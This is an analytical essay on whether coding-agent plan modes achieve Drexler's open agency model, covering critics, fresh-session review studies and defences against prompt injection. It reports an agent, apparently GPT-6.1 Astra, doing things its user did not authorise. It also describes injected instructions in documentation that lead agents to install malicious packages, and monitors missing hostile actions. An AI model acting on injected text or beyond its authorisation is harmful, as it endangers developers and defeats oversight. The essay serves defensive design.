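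Plan mode looks like another everyday case of Drexler's open agency model. The argument that it achieves what Drexler wants depends on five premises: the plan comes before the action, the judge is independent of the planner, the judge has alternatives to choose from, the executor is held to the chosen plan, and the executor has no aims of its own.

### The plan comes before the action

Products come closest to meeting this premise, since software blocks edits before approval in Kiro's command-line planner and in most Claude Code sessions. But an integrated agent keeps planning after approval, and it may then make decisions, such as where to keep the login counters, without ever proposing them to the developer.

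Drexler could reply that his model doesn't need a complete plan at the start either, since he wants incremental actions and expects plans to change as results come in. But in an open agency, monitors and evaluators outside the executor guide the changes, whereas in a plan mode the executing model changes course by itself and the developer hears about it afterwards, if at all.

### The judge is independent of the planner

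The developer is in some ways a better judge than any model, because she shares no training with the agent, has her own idea of what she wants, and will have to live with the result.

But her evidence comes mostly from the agent she is judging. The agent chose which files to open, which findings to mention and which risks to leave out. If its plan omits the mobile login, she can't tell whether the agent checked that route or never found it. Reading the code herself would use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save her.

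Another model can do some of that reading. In GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, a critic called Rubber Duck uses a different company's model to review the agent's plans, code and tests. GitHub launched it with a GPT critic for sessions running Claude, and in May GitHub (2026) added a Claude critic for sessions running GPT. The critic can read the project but can't edit it. GitHub expects the critic's reviews to help most right after the agent drafts a plan, and reports that it once caught a proposed scheduler that would have started and exited without running any jobs.

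In GitHub's own test on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The launch post doesn't give the underlying scores. It also doesn't compare the GPT critic with a second Claude session, so the gain may come from having any second review, or from GPT-5.4 being a strong model.

The critic has much less authority than Drexler's critics. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the main agent, which also writes the plan, usually decides when to consult the critic and always decides what to do with the feedback. The developer who approves the plan sees the main agent's summary of the critique. She can reduce the main agent's control by typing "Rubber duck your plan" before she approves anything.

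### What a fresh session adds

A simpler way to get a separate judge is to open a new session with the same model and show it the plan without the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all in Korean, and five errors were planted in each piece. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions, with three runs of each.

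The main score, F1, combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error:

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Errors found, of 5 | F1 | Compared with the fresh session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh session | Only the finished piece | 1.4 | 28.6% | |
| One review in the original session | The whole conversation | 1.4 | 27.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.26) |
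| Helper agent | The request and the finished piece | 1.1 | 23.8% | No significant difference (p = 0.057) |
| Second review in the original session | The conversation and the first review | 1.1 | 21.7% | Significantly worse (p = 0.004) |

The fresh session clearly beat only one of the three alternatives, a second review in the original session. Song had first reported an advantage over all three, but that came from the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%. In the other two runs, it scored 25.0% and 23.7%.

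Song later excluded one run of the single-review condition because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been genuine model output. With that run included, all three differences would have been significant. The reviewers also wrote in different languages, with the fresh sessions and helper agents using English and the others Korean. The scoring program compared their findings with Korean descriptions of the errors.

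A developer who wants a second opinion on a plan should therefore ask for it in a new session. These results don't show that the new session will judge the plan better than the original agent would if she asked it to check its work once. They also concern finished pieces, and a reviewer who reads only the plan can't check what it leaves out.

### There are alternatives to choose from

Because Claude Code's plan contains only the recommended approach, the agent has already done the selecting before the developer sees anything.

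Products offer some choice through the agent's multiple-choice questions and, in large projects, through helper agents that draft designs. But the main agent writes the questions and picks among the drafts. If the user rejects a plan, the same model writes another with the first plan still in its context, and will probably produce a variation on it.

She can get genuinely competing plans by giving the same request to two or three products that run models from different makers. This requires no extra coding, because she compares only the plans' text. The differences are also the quickest part to read. If one plan uses a database table and another uses server memory, she has found an open decision that neither plan listed. She has to compare the plans herself, though, or have another model do it.

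Rival planners help less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each planner has a 30% chance of overlooking the mobile login. If the three planners err independently, all of them miss it in 2.7% of cases (0.3³). If they always err together, all of them miss it in 30% of cases, and their agreement might wrongly reassure her.

A later experiment on the same 30 pieces of work gives some idea of how much real models' blind spots overlap. Song (2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*) paired a fresh Claude session with a GPT-5.4 reviewer. In the first run of each, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their results had been independent, together they would have found about 96. They found 85, so they shared some blind spots, though some errors may simply be hard for any reviewer to find.

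Two fresh Claude sessions together matched 64, significantly fewer than the mixed pair but the same number as GPT-5.4 alone in its first run. Two GPT-5.4 reviews came close to the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't significant. The mixed pair may therefore have done better than the Claude pair because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer, not because the models differed.

### The executor is held to the choice

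Plan approval in current products does little to constrain the executor, because they mostly rely on the model to follow the plan. In Drexler's open agency model, each executor has a bounded task, a budget and a schedule, and someone else monitors the results.

Claude Code's two-model setting, which Anthropic's *Model configuration* calls `opusplan`, comes closer to his division of labour. On Anthropic's own service it currently plans with Opus 5.5 and executes with Sonnet 5.5, but on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service it executes with the much older Sonnet 4.5. In auto mode, a classifier that often runs on a third model, Sonnet 5, reviews the riskier actions. The three models then act as planner, executor and monitor, which are three of the roles in an open agency.

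Changing the model doesn't change the executor's tools or permissions, however, and Sonnet can revise the plan as freely as Opus could have. The classifier doesn't check the work against the plan either.

Clearing the planning conversation at approval probably brings the setup closer to Drexler's open agency model than switching from Opus to Sonnet does. The developer and Sonnet then work from the same text, so an assumption that Opus mentioned only in conversation can no longer affect the work. However, Sonnet also loses any useful remarks from that conversation.

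By contrast, Anthropic advises users of the Fable models, its most capable in Claude Code, to describe the outcome instead of the steps and let the model plan the path. That is reasonable advice for getting a job done, but it leaves a monitor with no steps to check.

A team can add the missing controls itself, for example by having a script compare the changed files with the plan. These controls work equally well whether one model both plans and executes or one model plans and another executes.

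### The executor brings no aims of its own

Training on whole tasks gives a model an aim, in the sense that it tends to finish the task and get the tests passing, whichever plan the user picks. The problems OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that this tendency can lead an agent to do things its user didn't authorise.

Plan approval therefore fails if the premise is read literally, but Drexler's model doesn't need the literal version. He writes that the model describes "roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", and that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any of them. He also expects some misalignment to remain after training, and relies on the structure of tasks and relationships to limit the damage. He accepts an executor with unwanted dispositions if it can't do much with them. A coding agent in plan mode fails this weaker test too if approval gives it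 a shell and broad permission to edit the project.

Drexler calls agents built on language models opaque and unitary, and "perhaps not the best point of departure for developing safe AI". Writing out a plan makes such an agent a little less opaque but no less unitary.

In an online exchange with Drexler, a critic identified as Nate argues that if AI is split into services, either the separate systems are too limited to matter, or one of them is capable enough to contain the entire problem of making a powerful AI do what people want. The executor in a coding agent may be an example of the second case, since it reads, decides, edits and tests.

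Drexler's answer depends on the systems really being different from one another, not on keeping them weak. He thinks large conspiracies are hard to hold together, and that "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment". In other words, if the planner, critics and monitors are different enough, they are unlikely to cooperate against the people who use them.

### Whether copies of one model count as separate

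Two copies of the same model can count as separate if separation means separate roles. In another article, Drexler argues that language models can readily play diverse roles within one system. A fresh session has a different task and context from the planner's, and it has made no earlier choices that it might defend.

There is evidence that this affects a model's judgement. Song cites a 2026 study by Ken Tsui, who found that 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when these appeared as someone else's text. The average "blind spot rate" was 64.5%.

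Copies of a model still share the gaps in its training. In Song's second experiment, of the planted errors found by at least one of two sessions, both sessions found 52–62% when they ran the same model and 37–46% when they ran different models. That difference is real but modest, and sessions of the same model differ a good deal by chance.

Models from different makers aren't fully independent either. Song cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, so using models from different makers may provide less separation as models improve.

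The best single reviewer from another company, GPT-5.4, scored 32.3% against 28.6% for the fresh Claude session, which isn't a significant difference. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work. A different model can also make new kinds of mistakes. Of the false alarms from other companies' models, 9.4% seem to have come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, usually when the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist.

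The fresh Claude session did best on code, but on the tutorials every reviewer from another maker beat every Claude condition, with F1 scores of 30.1–42.1% against 17.4–24.5%. A plan is prose about code, so it may be worth sending the plan to another maker's model and the code to a fresh session of the model that wrote it. However, Song didn't test these differences for significance, and both studies are single-author papers based partly on records that Song couldn't verify.

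The reviewer's instructions may matter as much as the choice of model. When Song had fresh sessions check the draft of the first paper, one found 15 errors but missed the wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 references. Another session, asked to check the references, found them. A developer might likewise learn more by asking one copy "which ways of logging in does this plan miss?" than by asking three models whether the plan looks good.

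Models can be separate to different degrees, and even a copy of the same model can help with ordinary mistakes. The case for separation is weaker when an agent has unwanted aims. Opus, Sonnet and the classifier all come from Anthropic, and similar training probably taught them to value much the same things. If Anthropic's methods left a harmful disposition in one of them, the others are the models most likely to share it. Drexler's argument from diversity therefore gives little reassurance about these three models.

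### Plans fixed before the agent reads untrusted text

Security researchers use a stricter separation against prompt injection, an attack in which an agent obeys instructions contained in text it reads. For example, someone might use a library's online documentation to hide instructions for coding agents to install a malicious package.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs that limit such attacks. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent turns the user's request into a fixed list of tool calls before it sees any untrusted text. If a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to their manager, the list has two steps: read today's calendar, then email the manager. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, because the agent may only make the listed calls.

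Plan mode offers no such guarantee. The planner reads files and perhaps web pages before it writes the plan, so an injected instruction can get into the plan itself. After approval, the model chooses each step based on everything in its context, so a page it opens during execution can introduce steps the developer never saw. The developer may notice a strange line in the plan, and Claude Code's classifier looks for actions that seem to follow hostile content, but both can miss things, whereas the fixed list would work even if the developer never read it.

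The pattern protects only the choice of actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the malicious calendar entry could still rewrite the body of the email, and that the pattern doesn't help if the injection is in the user's own prompt. This is a serious gap for a coding agent, because a step like "Edit `auth/login.py`" looks harmless in a plan even if the agent goes on to write dangerous code in that file. An attacker could also have the agent import a malicious package, and wait for the developer to install it when the program fails to run.

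A coding agent would struggle to follow the pattern anyway, because it can't plan its edits without knowing what the files contain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't recommend it for software engineering, one of their ten case studies. They propose that a model without tools read outside documentation and code and give the coding agent only a strictly formatted description, for instance with method names limited to 30 characters. The coding agent then never sees the original text, but it also loses the explanations and examples.

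The threat they describe comes from outside documentation and third-party code, which suggests a compromise. The agent could read the developer's own project and fix a list of the packages, commands and websites it will need before opening anything from outside. The developer would approve that list together with the plan, and the harness would block everything else. An attacker could still influence the code, but a web page could no longer get an unlisted package installed.

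Letting the plan change during the work reopens the gap. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which results can alter the plan and an approver, usually another model, oversees the changes. The paper warns that the existing system Progent feeds unfiltered results to the model that updates its rules, so an attacker can target that model. An agent working from an approved plan similarly lets results change what it does at every step, but no approver oversees the changes.

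For some tasks, an agent may lose little by fixing its steps in advance. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, a web agent that writes a complete program before it reads any untrusted page. No attack in the tests succeeded, and Baya did better on the tasks than agents that chose their steps as they went. It is doubtful that this would carry over to coding, because an edit depends more on the code around it than a program for using a website depends on what the pages say.

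According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), designers first separated the planner from the executor to make agents more capable, rather than as a safety measure. The separation has since become a convenient place to judge what an agent intends before it acts. The paper's architecture refuses any planned step that needs authority the people and systems behind the request don't have, however persuasive the text that led to it. A user at an approval screen, by contrast, judges by a text, and a persuasive one can mislead her.

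### Partial separation, or one agent that pauses

In its favour, plan approval gives the most important role, deciding, to a person instead of the agent. She decides before the agent changes anything and can reject a plan with almost no effort. She also has less in common with the agent than any other critic would, and knows better what she wants. Drexler, too, wants people to make the important choices, with AI systems advising. He wouldn't ask for much more on a small job like the login limit, and a team that wants more can add rival plans, an outside critic and a check on the changed files.

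On an unfavourable reading, the product is still a single agent that pauses for approval. The agent chooses what to read and which option to recommend, and it interprets the plan after approval. Even the second model in GitHub's product returns its criticism to the agent it criticises. Removing the approval screen would not change the permission rules, the classifier or the executor's tools.

The right verdict depends on which failure worries her. If the agent has misunderstood her, the pause for approval is valuable because an honest plan will often show the misunderstanding, and she is the best person to spot it. If an injected instruction or a disposition from training leads the agent to do something other than what it wrote, she can't see that in the plan, and her approval doesn't prevent it. The second verdict better describes plan modes as shipped. Asking another maker's model for a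 second plan helps with the first kind of failure, but only limits on what the executor can do help with the second.
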